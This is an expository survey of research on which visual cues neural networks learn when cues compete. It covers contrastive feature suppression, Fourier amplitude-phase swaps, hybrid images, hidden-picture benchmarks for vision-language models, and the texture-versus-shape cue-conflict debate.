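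*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a network should learn the harder cue. It compares learning to sending the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender describes a rule and then whatever the rule fails to predict. A more complicated rule takes extra bits to describe, so it is worth using only if it saves more bits than that on the labels.

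If the digit always agrees with the label, the sender has nothing to correct and no reason to describe vehicles. If it agrees 99% of the time, corrections take about 0.08 bits per image. That is about 80 bits for 1,000 images but about 4,000 bits for 50,000, which could exceed the extra bits needed to describe a more complicated rule. The theory therefore predicts that more training data can move a network from a simple cue to a complex one. Marty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly artificial benchmark. The theory also implies that a small training set can be an advantage if the complex cue is the unreliable one.

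One experiment by Shah and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. They gave networks one single-cut cue that allowed only 95% accuracy, together with 49 seven-band cues that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the imperfect cue. Their accuracy on test data was about 95%, and it fell to 50% when that cue was random. By contrast, networks trained without that cue reached 100%.

A rough calculation suggests that a good compressor would use a seven-band cue rather than the imperfect cue the models learned. The imperfect cue gives no information about a tenth of the 40,000 training points, and listing the labels of those points would take about 4,000 bits. A rule based on one seven-band cue consists of a direction in 50-dimensional space and six cuts, which is 56 numbers, or about 900 bits at 16 bits each. The rule with the shortest description may not be the one that training finds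 most easily.

### Competing cues without labels

In all these experiments, the labels determine which cues are useful. Contrastive learning uses no labels. It makes two altered copies, or views, of every image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours at random. The network turns each view into a list of numbers and learns to match views of the same image. SimCLR, a widely used version, minimises this loss for each view:

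loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two views of one image, from −1 to 1. The sum includes s⁺ and the view's similarity to every view of the other images in the batch. The temperature, τ, determines how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar views of other images. After training, researchers usually freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features to see what information they contain.

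A model can lower this loss by using any cue that both views share and that differs between images, even one unrelated to objects. Colour is such a cue in ordinary photographs, because two crops of the same scene tend to have similar colours. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why SimCLR learns much worse features without random colour changes to the views.

DigitOnImageNet makes the competition explicit. Each ImageNet photograph has nine copies of one digit on it, so most crops probably still contain a digit. The researchers varied how many different handwritten digit images they used. With 16, about 64 photographs in a batch of 1,024 would share each digit image, and the network would have to use the photographs to tell them apart. With thousands, the handwriting alone would be almost enough to identify each photograph.

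The number of digits made little difference to the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet labels. For SimCLR, more digits made its features better for reading digits but much worse for recognising objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the network's final layers hardly affected this trade-off.

A digit in this set is no more informative about the object class than a digit in a Fusion image, so it does not help a supervised network classify the object. A contrastive network, however, must predict which views come from the same image, and the digit is an excellent cue for that. Whether two cues compete therefore depends on both the training objective and how the researcher pairs the source images.

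Chen and colleagues also took ordinary images and added channels containing only a random binary number, identical in both views. A few bits were enough to ruin the features that SimCLR learned from MNIST, and the same happened with larger datasets. Each added bit doubles the number of possible values. Ten bits give 1,024 values, so in a batch of 1,024 images, most would share their number with at most one or two others. To make the network learn from the picture itself, the batch size would have to double with every bit. The random bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input and therefore has to capture most of the picture.

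### A large digit and a small one

The same researchers found that a large object can prevent a network from learning about a small one. They placed two MNIST digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 × 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. After training, they tested the network's features on single digits. The table shows the accuracy for the small digit.

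| Training | Other digit 20 × 20 | 40 × 40 | 50 × 50 | 60 × 60 | 80 × 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At τ = 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to that of an untrained network. Each test image contained only one digit, so the large digit can't have hidden the small one during the test. Random crops might often remove a small digit from one of the two views, but this can't fully explain the drop, because the same small digit was easy to learn when its partner was equally small.

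A lower temperature delayed the decline. A competing view that is 0.2 less similar than the correct one counts 2.7 times less in the sum at τ = 0.2, but about 55 times less at τ = 0.05. At the lower temperature, the loss therefore comes mostly from the few most similar competitors. These may be images whose large digits look alike, so the small digit helps tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues use the term feature suppression for cases where a network learns one cue at the expense of another. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, showed that minimising the contrastive loss doesn't rule it out. With very many competing images, the loss is lowest when a network gives both views of an image the same output and spreads different images evenly over all possible outputs. If one cue varies evenly enough, a network can meet both conditions using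 that cue alone. A network that discards a given cue can therefore reach the same minimum loss as one that keeps it. Real digits and photographs don't meet the proof's assumption of perfectly even variation, but experiments on them support the same conclusion.

Robinson and colleagues trained seven networks with different settings on STL10 object photographs overlaid with copies of an MNIST digit. Networks with a lower loss tended to be better at reading the digits and worse at recognising the objects. Choosing the network with the lowest loss would probably have given one of the worst at recognising objects. Seven networks are a small sample, but 33 networks trained on artificial shapes showed a similar conflict between colour and both shape and texture. Lowering the temperature improved the shape and texture features but made the colour features worse.

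Whether a network has suppressed a cue depends partly on the definition of suppression. For Robinson and colleagues, a network suppresses a cue only if changing the cue has no effect on the distribution of the network's outputs. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to leukaemia diagnosis, uses a broader definition, under which suppression occurs if the network's output fails to preserve at least one of a chosen set of features. The 39.9% accuracy for the small digit at τ = 0.05 would count as suppression only under the broader definition, because some information about that digit remains.

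### From digits to captions

Suppression also varies between contrastive methods. In *Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024), each image had three colour channels from a CIFAR-10 photograph and a fourth channel with an MNIST digit. SimCLR's features allowed 99% accuracy on the digits but 10% on the objects, the same as guessing. MoCo-v2, which compares each view with a stored queue of earlier images, reached 98% on the digits and 77% on the objects.

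To make a network learn more than one cue, Zhang and colleagues train in stages. They cluster the images by the features learned in the first stage, then train a new network to tell apart only images in the same cluster. If the first network used the digits, images in a cluster tend to have similar digits, so the new network needs another cue. Finally, they combine the features from all stages so that the first cue isn't lost.

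They applied this method to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP is also contrastive, but it uses a picture and its caption instead of two views. They tested the model on MMVP, a benchmark about visual details that CLIP often misses, such as which way an animal is facing. The original model averaged 20.0% and scored only 6.7% each on questions about quantity and position. Training in stages raised the average to 32.6%.

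Zhang and colleagues attribute CLIP's poor results to feature suppression, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for blended images. In DigitOnImageNet, the researchers know that both views contain the digit and the object. A caption, however, may not mention which way a rabbit is facing. Learning the direction then wouldn't help CLIP match the picture with its caption, even without a competing cue. The improvement after combining several networks suggests that at least some of the missing detail could be learned from the training data, although the combination also gives the final model more features to work with.

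## Can frequency content and layout come from different images?

The blends described so far combine pixels, so each source image contributes both its coarse shapes and its fine detail. Researchers can also use the Fourier transform to separate images into components before combining them. One method combines the strength of one image's spatial frequencies with the layout of another. Hybrid images combine the coarse structure of one image with the fine detail of another.

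### An image as a sum of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites a greyscale image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes across the whole picture. It has a direction, a spatial frequency (how many stripes fit across the image), an amplitude (how much the stripes differ in brightness) and a phase (where the bright stripes lie). For an image x of N × N pixels, the transform gives one complex number for each pair of frequencies u and v:

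F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N) = A(u, v) · exp(iφ(u, v))

The sum runs over all pixels. The size of the number, A, is the amplitude, and its angle, φ, is the phase. At u = v = 0 the formula adds up the pixel values, so the amplitude there measures the image's overall brightness. An inverse transform turns the waves back into the image.

To combine the amplitudes of image 1 with the phases of image 2, a program takes four steps:

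1. Transform both images.
2. Keep the amplitudes A₁ from image 1 and the phases φ₂ from image 2.
3. Compute A₁ · exp(iφ₂) at every frequency.
4. Apply the inverse transform to the result.

For colour images, the program does this separately for red, green and blue.

In a row of four pixels, swapping amplitudes and phases between two images shows that the width of a shape comes from the amplitudes and its position from the phases. Image 1 is a soft bump centred on the first pixel, (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The waves repeat, so the last pixel counts as a neighbour of the first. The bump's amplitudes are 2, 1, 0 and 1. Image 2 is a single bright dot on the second pixel, (0, 1, 0, 0), with phases of 0°, −90°, 180° and 90°. Combining the bump's amplitudes with the dot's phases gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), a soft bump centred on the second pixel. The opposite swap gives (1, 0, 0, 0), a sharp dot on the first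 pixel, if the program assigns a phase of zero to the wave that the bump lacks.

### Why the phase image usually wins

Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, swapped the amplitudes and phases of two photographs. Each new image looked most like the photograph its phases came from. Swaps between two recorded sentences had the same effect. A picture also stayed recognisable when they kept its phases and set every amplitude to 1. Keeping the amplitudes and setting every phase to zero leaves the picture unrecognisable. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) describe the result as a small bright region on a dark background.

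Oppenheim and Lim's explanation is that people recognise pictures largely by the positions of lines and edges. An edge appears where many waves line up, and their phases determine where that happens. For example, shifting a whole picture changes only its phases.

Photographs also tend to have similar amplitudes, which are large at low frequencies and fall steadily towards high ones. Replacing one photograph's amplitudes with another's therefore changes the image less than one might expect. Setting all the amplitudes to 1 strengthens the high frequencies, which sharpens edges without moving them.

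Oppenheim and Lim offer these as informal arguments and give cases where phase isn't enough. Making the amplitudes equal turns any signal whose phases are all zero into a single spike. It also makes a steady vowel lose its identity, which depends on a few strong frequencies. A regular texture, such as woven cloth, probably behaves more like the vowel than like a photograph of a street.

### Is this statistics against content?

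Amplitude carries information about object content as well as low-level statistics, so the two kinds of information do not divide cleanly between phase and amplitude. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, cite work by Torralba and Oliva, who used image statistics to predict whether a scene contained certain objects. A street full of buildings, for example, has many vertical and horizontal edges, which increase the amplitude of waves in two directions.

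Phase holds the position of every small edge and speck of texture as well as the arrangement of whole objects. It also constrains the amplitudes, so amplitude and phase are not independent descriptions of a photograph. Oppenheim and Lim review proofs that phase alone determines a picture, apart from an overall scale factor, if the picture has known borders and lacks certain symmetries. Their program started from the phases of a 128 × 128 image and, after 50 rounds of correction, recovered a picture that looked identical to the original. The method needs phases at twice as many frequencies in each direction as an ordinary swap uses, so a swapped image doesn't preserve everything about the original.

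Swapping can also produce impossible pixel values. Combining the amplitudes of (1, 0, 0, 0) with the phases of (0, 1, 0.5, 0) gives about (−0.22, 0.95, 0.22, 0.05), but a pixel value cannot be lower than 0, which is black. If the program clips the negative value to 0, the total brightness rises from 1 to 1.22, and the amplitudes no longer match those of image 1.

Swapping amplitudes also degrades smooth areas. The waves that make up a photograph cancel out across a clear sky, but with another image's amplitudes they cancel only partly and leave ripples or haze. The amplitude image also sets the average of each colour channel, and so the overall tint. A model that gives a strange answer to a swapped image may be reacting to any of these side effects.

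### Do networks follow the amplitudes?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) argued in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* that convolutional networks depend too much on amplitude. When they combined the phases of a revolver image with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image, a network classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle, although the revolver is still easy to see. Swapping the amplitudes of two CIFAR-10 photographs likewise swapped the network's predictions.

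These examples are striking, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers didn't test people on the swapped images, and relied on earlier studies for the claim that people depend more on phase. A jigsaw puzzle has a regular texture, so its amplitudes are unusually informative. Style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, tests reliance on texture more directly.

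The training experiments are stronger evidence. Chen, Peng and colleagues kept the phases and label of each training image but took its amplitudes from another image chosen at random. Because the pairing was independent, the borrowed amplitudes couldn't help a network predict the label. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The average error rate was 19.7%, compared with 29.0% for standard training and 23.5% for mixup, which averages pixels.

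They also swapped amplitudes between two altered copies of the same image, which lowered the error rate to 12.2%. Using both kinds of swap lowered it to 10.0%. AugMix, an existing method that mixes similarly altered copies without a Fourier swap, reached 12.5%, so much of the benefit of swapping within an image may come from the alterations.

Results on ImageNet-C, the equivalent set for ImageNet, fit the idea that these networks had become less sensitive to amplitude. Errors are scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. Swapping amplitudes between images lowered the error for reduced contrast from 79 to 58 and for fog from 75 to 55. Reducing contrast shrinks the amplitudes but doesn't change the phases. Glass blur does change the phases, because it shuffles nearby pixels and so moves edges, and its error fell only from 90 to 89.

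The gain against adversarial perturbations was much smaller, so resistance to fog and noise evidently does not bring much resistance to attacks. When the researchers added both kinds of swap to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, rose from 43.2% to 45.7% at ε = 8/255.

### Removing frequencies from one image

Jo and Bengio used a simpler method with no second source image. They made two altered versions each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the low-frequency version, they kept only waves below a cut-off frequency. In the random version, they deleted about 10% of the waves, the same ones in every image. They chose the settings by eye so that the objects and digits still looked recognisable.

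They then trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the error rates of a 200-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Original test images | Low frequencies only | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random deletion | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

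A network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors when fine detail was removed from the test images. Extra depth hardly helped, as a 92-layer network still had an error rate of 25.75% on these images. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of high-level concepts.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. The network trained on low frequencies did nearly as well on ordinary photographs as the network trained on ordinary photographs. Coarse structure is therefore enough for the task, but ordinary training doesn't require a network to work without fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they filtered CIFAR-10. Fine detail, such as a cat's fur, can also be real evidence of what an object is, so a network that uses it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

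Networks seem to need much less detail to recognize digits than objects. Based on a count of the frequencies inside the cut-offs, the low-frequency version kept about 6% of the frequencies in SVHN's house-number images and 37% of those in CIFAR-10's object images. Yet the error rate of the 200-layer network trained on original images rose by only 6.4 percentage points on house numbers, compared with 18.2 on objects. The SVHN networks also had more training data, which may have helped.

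### Hybrid images

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two pictures. The filters G₁ and G₂ are close to 1 at low frequencies and fall towards 0 at high ones, so the formula keeps the coarse part of picture 1 and the fine part of picture 2. An inverse transform then gives the blended image. An α-blend instead keeps each source's weight constant across frequencies.

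Oliva and colleagues used Gaussian filters, which fall off gradually and so avoid the ripples, called ringing, that a sharp cut-off like Jo and Bengio's leaves beside strong edges. They define a filter's cut-off as the frequency at which its value is one half. In one of their examples, the cut-offs are 16 cycles per image for G₁ and 48 for G₂. At 32 cycles, the hybrid keeps about 6% of the coarse picture's amplitude and 27% of the fine picture's, so the two overlap little. With more overlap, the image looks ambiguous up close.

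What people see in a hybrid image depends on how far away they are. Suppose the image spans 8 degrees of a viewer's field of vision. Detail at 48 cycles per image is then 6 cycles per degree, which is easy to see. From ten times as far away, it is about 60 cycles per degree, roughly the limit of good eyesight, while the coarse picture's 16 cycles per image are only 20 per degree. The fine picture fades, and the viewer sees the coarse one instead. Averaging two complete pictures doesn't have this effect, because both contain all frequencies.

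Which image people use also depends on how long they see the hybrid and what they are asked. Oliva and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people named the coarse scene after seeing a hybrid for 30 milliseconds, but the fine one after 150. The participants didn't notice that there were two scenes. When people saw a hybrid face for 50 milliseconds, they judged its emotion from the coarse face, but used the coarse and fine faces equally often to judge its gender.

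A hybrid can therefore show which frequencies a viewer uses for a given task. It doesn't separate statistics from object content, because both halves contain a recognisable object. It also differs from a photograph, where an edge at one scale usually has a matching edge at the next, because it breaks that link between the coarse and fine halves.

### Hidden pictures and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, often miss coarse pictures hidden under fine detail. Most recent tests of this use generated images rather than hybrids in Oliva's sense. Researchers typically give an image generator a black-and-white word or shape, and an add-on called ControlNet makes the light and dark areas of the generated scene follow it. The scene might look like a city park from close up but show a word when the viewer squints. No filter can exactly separate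 the word from the scene, because the generator forms the scene around the word instead of adding the word to a finished scene.

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in realistic scenes and in noise patterns. Ten people read at least 99% of them. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged between 3.3% and 5.2% on the scenes and between 1.2% and 28.5% on the noise patterns. They read at least 87% of the characters on a plain background. Asking the models to imagine squinting or stepping back made little difference.

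Blurring and shrinking the images helped Qwen3-VL-8B a lot, but the best amount depended on the size of the characters. Tu and colleagues gave the model each original image, which was 1,000 pixels square, together with one or more processed copies. To make each copy, they filtered out all waves above a cutoff frequency and then shrank the image.

| Processed copy | Large characters | Medium | Small |
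|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 cycles per image, shrunk to 100 pixels | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
| Up to 12 cycles, shrunk to 200 pixels | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| Up to 25 cycles, shrunk to 400 pixels | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| All three copies | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

Strong blur reveals a large character but erases a small one. With all three copies, the model's overall accuracy rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. The method also raised accuracy from 22.0% to 88.0% on hidden MNIST digits and from 8.5% to 51.5% on hidden Fashion-MNIST clothes.

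The effect of filtering also depends on the model. *Illusory VQA* (2024) reports that filtering raised LLaVA's accuracy on hidden MNIST digits from 40.11% to 70.55%. CLIP's accuracy on the digits was about 92% with or without filtering, and filtering lowered its accuracy on hidden animals from 94.36% to 88.73%.

### How much does shrinking help?

In *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), shrinking the images seemed to solve the problem almost completely on its own. The researchers tested 11 models on HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. When asked directly, the models found at most 5.36% of the hidden items. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy to between 91% and 100%. Changing brightness and contrast almost never helped.

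*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on the 56 text images from the same set. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3-VL-235B scored between 12.5% and 33.9% at one-eighth of the original size, and between 8.9% and 25.0% at 40 × 40 pixels. Two human readers averaged only 35.7%, even though they were allowed to squint.

The two teams used different models and image sizes, which may account for some of the disagreement. When a model's first answer failed, Li and colleagues also asked a follow-up question that named the hidden item. Their results for shrunken images may include answers to that question, which a model could get right by simply agreeing, so the near-perfect figures should be treated with caution.

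Peng and colleagues also collected 1,076 images with hidden text from a content-moderation system. Six people who transcribed the text scored 98.6 out of 100 for how closely their transcriptions matched the correct text. The models did far worse, and smaller images didn't help all of them.

| Model | Original image | One-eighth size | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
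| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Nearly all the images mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model reads Chinese. On those images, Claude and Qwen3.5-9B read the Latin letters equally well, but Qwen3.5-9B read the Chinese characters better.

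Shrinking an image removes fine detail and usually reduces the number of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides an image. To separate these effects, Peng and colleagues blurred the images without changing the number of tokens. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose by 5.2 to 14.4 points, depending on the amount of blur. When they limited each image to 64 tokens, blur raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Fine detail therefore interferes with reading even when the number of tokens stays the same. Increasing local contrast without removing detail did not help.

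Simple classifiers trained on the features of Qwen3.5-9B's image encoder could tell whether an image contained hidden text, with an AUC of at least 0.956. They were much worse at identifying individual characters, with an AUC of at most 0.718 for Chinese ones. After the researchers trained the whole model on such images, its score on the original moderation images rose from 26.5 to 88.6. Training only the image encoder raised the score to 71.1, and training only the language part raised it to 29.3. The model had mostly lacked training on this kind of image, like the network that could read MNIST-M only after training on it.

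## Can texture and shape blends show what a model relies on?

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture. This cue-conflict test became the standard way to measure a vision model's bias towards shape or texture. Critics have since argued that it reveals little about what models depend on in ordinary photographs.

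### How style transfer works

The pictures are made with style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) to repaint photographs in the style of famous artworks. Style transfer mixes the features of a trained network, whereas a Fourier swap mixes waves. Gatys and colleagues used VGG, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Each layer of VGG contains many filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the image.

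Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k in one layer for the new image, and P_ik the same response for the photograph that supplies the layout. The content loss compares the two position by position:

content loss = ½ Σ (F_ik − P_ik)²

It is low only if the same features appear in the same places. For texture, the method uses the Gram matrix, which *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) had proposed as a description of texture that discards position:

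G_ij = Σₖ F_ik · F_jk

An entry is large if filters i and j respond strongly at the same positions, wherever those are. Suppose an image has four positions, and one filter detects stripes while another detects brown patches. If their responses are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), both respond only at the first position, so their entry is 1. Swapping the first two positions gives (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the entry is still 1.

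The style loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and those of the texture image, scaled for each layer's size and summed over several layers. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to lower a weighted sum of the content and style losses. Gatys and colleagues took the content from one fairly deep layer and the style from five layers at different depths.

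They acknowledged that this method can't completely separate content from style, and that usually no image matches both sources perfectly. Style includes colour and small structures as well as surface pattern. A filter in a deep layer responds to a large region of the image, which might contain a wheel or an eye. The Gram matrix discards the wheel's position but can still record that the image contains one.

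Gram matrices also only partly match people's idea of texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used the Gram matrices of 12 networks to sort 5,640 photographs of textures into 47 clusters. They compared the clusters with 47 categories based on human labels, such as "striped" and "woven". Clusters that matched the categories perfectly would provide about 5.5 bits of information about a photograph's category, but the best clusters provided about 2.7. Another clustering method might recover more.

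### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They took shapes from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and textures from 48 photographs, three per category. Animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while a "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side.

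Both source images are natural photographs, but they don't have to come from different datasets. The researchers found most of the photographs with the same image search engine. They kept only those that all four test networks classified correctly, so that a network's failure to recognise a source image couldn't explain its answer to a blend.

The source images can be paired in 160 × 48 = 7,680 ways. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures, five for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture category. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture belong to the same category.

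Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers translated each network's answer from the thousand ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories. They then calculated

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape and N_texture count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. Later work still uses this formula, although *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median over categories, which can differ from the overall share.

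People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Changing the training data made ResNet-50 rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet and was not inherent in the architecture.

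BagNets, modified ResNets that can only combine evidence from small patches, help to explain why ImageNet might have this effect. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet put the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on the repainted images, the BagNet's score fell to 10.0% and the ResNet-50's to 79.0%. Small patches are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network has little need to learn larger features.

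### What do the pictures contain?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the pictures and the procedure. The first is that the texture cue also preserves colours and pieces of outline, so a boat with "chair texture" contains recognisable parts of chairs. This follows from how Gram matrices work, and recognisable parts of objects are almost inevitable when the texture photograph is full of bottles.

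The texture cue can also be hard for people to read. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of cue-conflict pictures. Participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Part of the human shape bias may therefore come from textures that people couldn't identify. But this can't explain the networks' answers, since the networks often identified the textures in the same kind of picture.

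Burgert and colleagues also point out that style transfer covers the whole picture, including the originally white background. A clock texture then fills the space around an airplane, and a network that adds up evidence from every position receives more evidence for "clock" than for "airplane". In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled black silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias became weaker. This result fits the objection, but the background may not be the only reason, because a silhouette also has an unusually crisp outline and lacks the contours inside the object.

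The third objection is that the 16 icons, which show the outlines of objects, may have steered people towards shape. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but they didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with names. The icons probably had a limited effect, because when Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore shape and choose the texture, that group's shape bias was still about 70%. An icon is a weaker hint than a direct instruction, although unreadable textures may have made the instruction hard to follow.

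### Preference and reliance

Even a perfect set of images with conflicting texture and shape would measure a model's preference, meaning which cue determines its answer when the two disagree. That can differ completely from its reliance on a cue, which is how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images when that cue is missing.

A network could give a category 4 points if the texture fits and 3 if the shape fits, then pick the category with the most points. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, it would pick "elephant" by 4 points to 3. Texture would win every other conflict too, so the network's shape bias would be 0%. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" would get 7 points. Without the texture, "cat" would still get 3 points and every other category would get none. The network doesn't rely on texture, even though texture decides every conflict, because it can classify the photograph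 correctly from either cue alone.

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories and suppressed one cue at a time. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph.

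The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, but the second was trained with a modern recipe that runs longer and uses more varied image alterations. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained on pictures and captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
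|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training considerably reduced the ResNet50's reliance on local shape.

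The comparison is uneven because the methods don't remove equal amounts of each cue. On the researchers' scales, where an unaltered image scores 1, the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52 at nearly the same setting, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left a shape score of 0.18. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have done much more damage.

Shuffling also adds false edges, or seams, where unrelated pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 6.9%, so the seams account for roughly half of the loss in that network. They had much less effect on ConvNeXtV2, which kept 91.1% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 34.7% after full shuffling. The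 seams therefore don't explain all of the damage from shuffling.

The scoring rule made a smaller difference. An answer counted only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%. Counting the network's most probable answer instead raises the standard ResNet50's figure for local shape from 28% to 36%.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. The pieces in a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A network that relied only on tiny patches of fur or skin would perform almost as well after the shuffling, apart from the effect of the seams. The standard ResNet50's large drop in performance suggests that it uses bigger structures, such as a head or a wheel. Burgert and colleagues call these structures local shape, but style transfer can carry them over as part of the texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that Geirhos and colleagues may have mistaken a reliance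 on local shape for a texture bias.

Reliance also varies with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reported that recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88.0% of them. Exceptions included zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls. ResNet50s trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced, and those trained on medical images often depended on colour.

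### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues object to the shape-bias formula. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2) = 80%. A network that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures has the same shape bias, although it is ten times as good at both. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures but no better at recognising shapes.

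Another problem is that the test allows only 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat" because "rabbit" isn't on the list. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, this restriction raised average accuracy on shapes from 4% to 20% and on textures from 21% to 30%. Its effect on a particular network's shape bias can be small. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of just under 20% with all labels and 22.2% with the restricted list.

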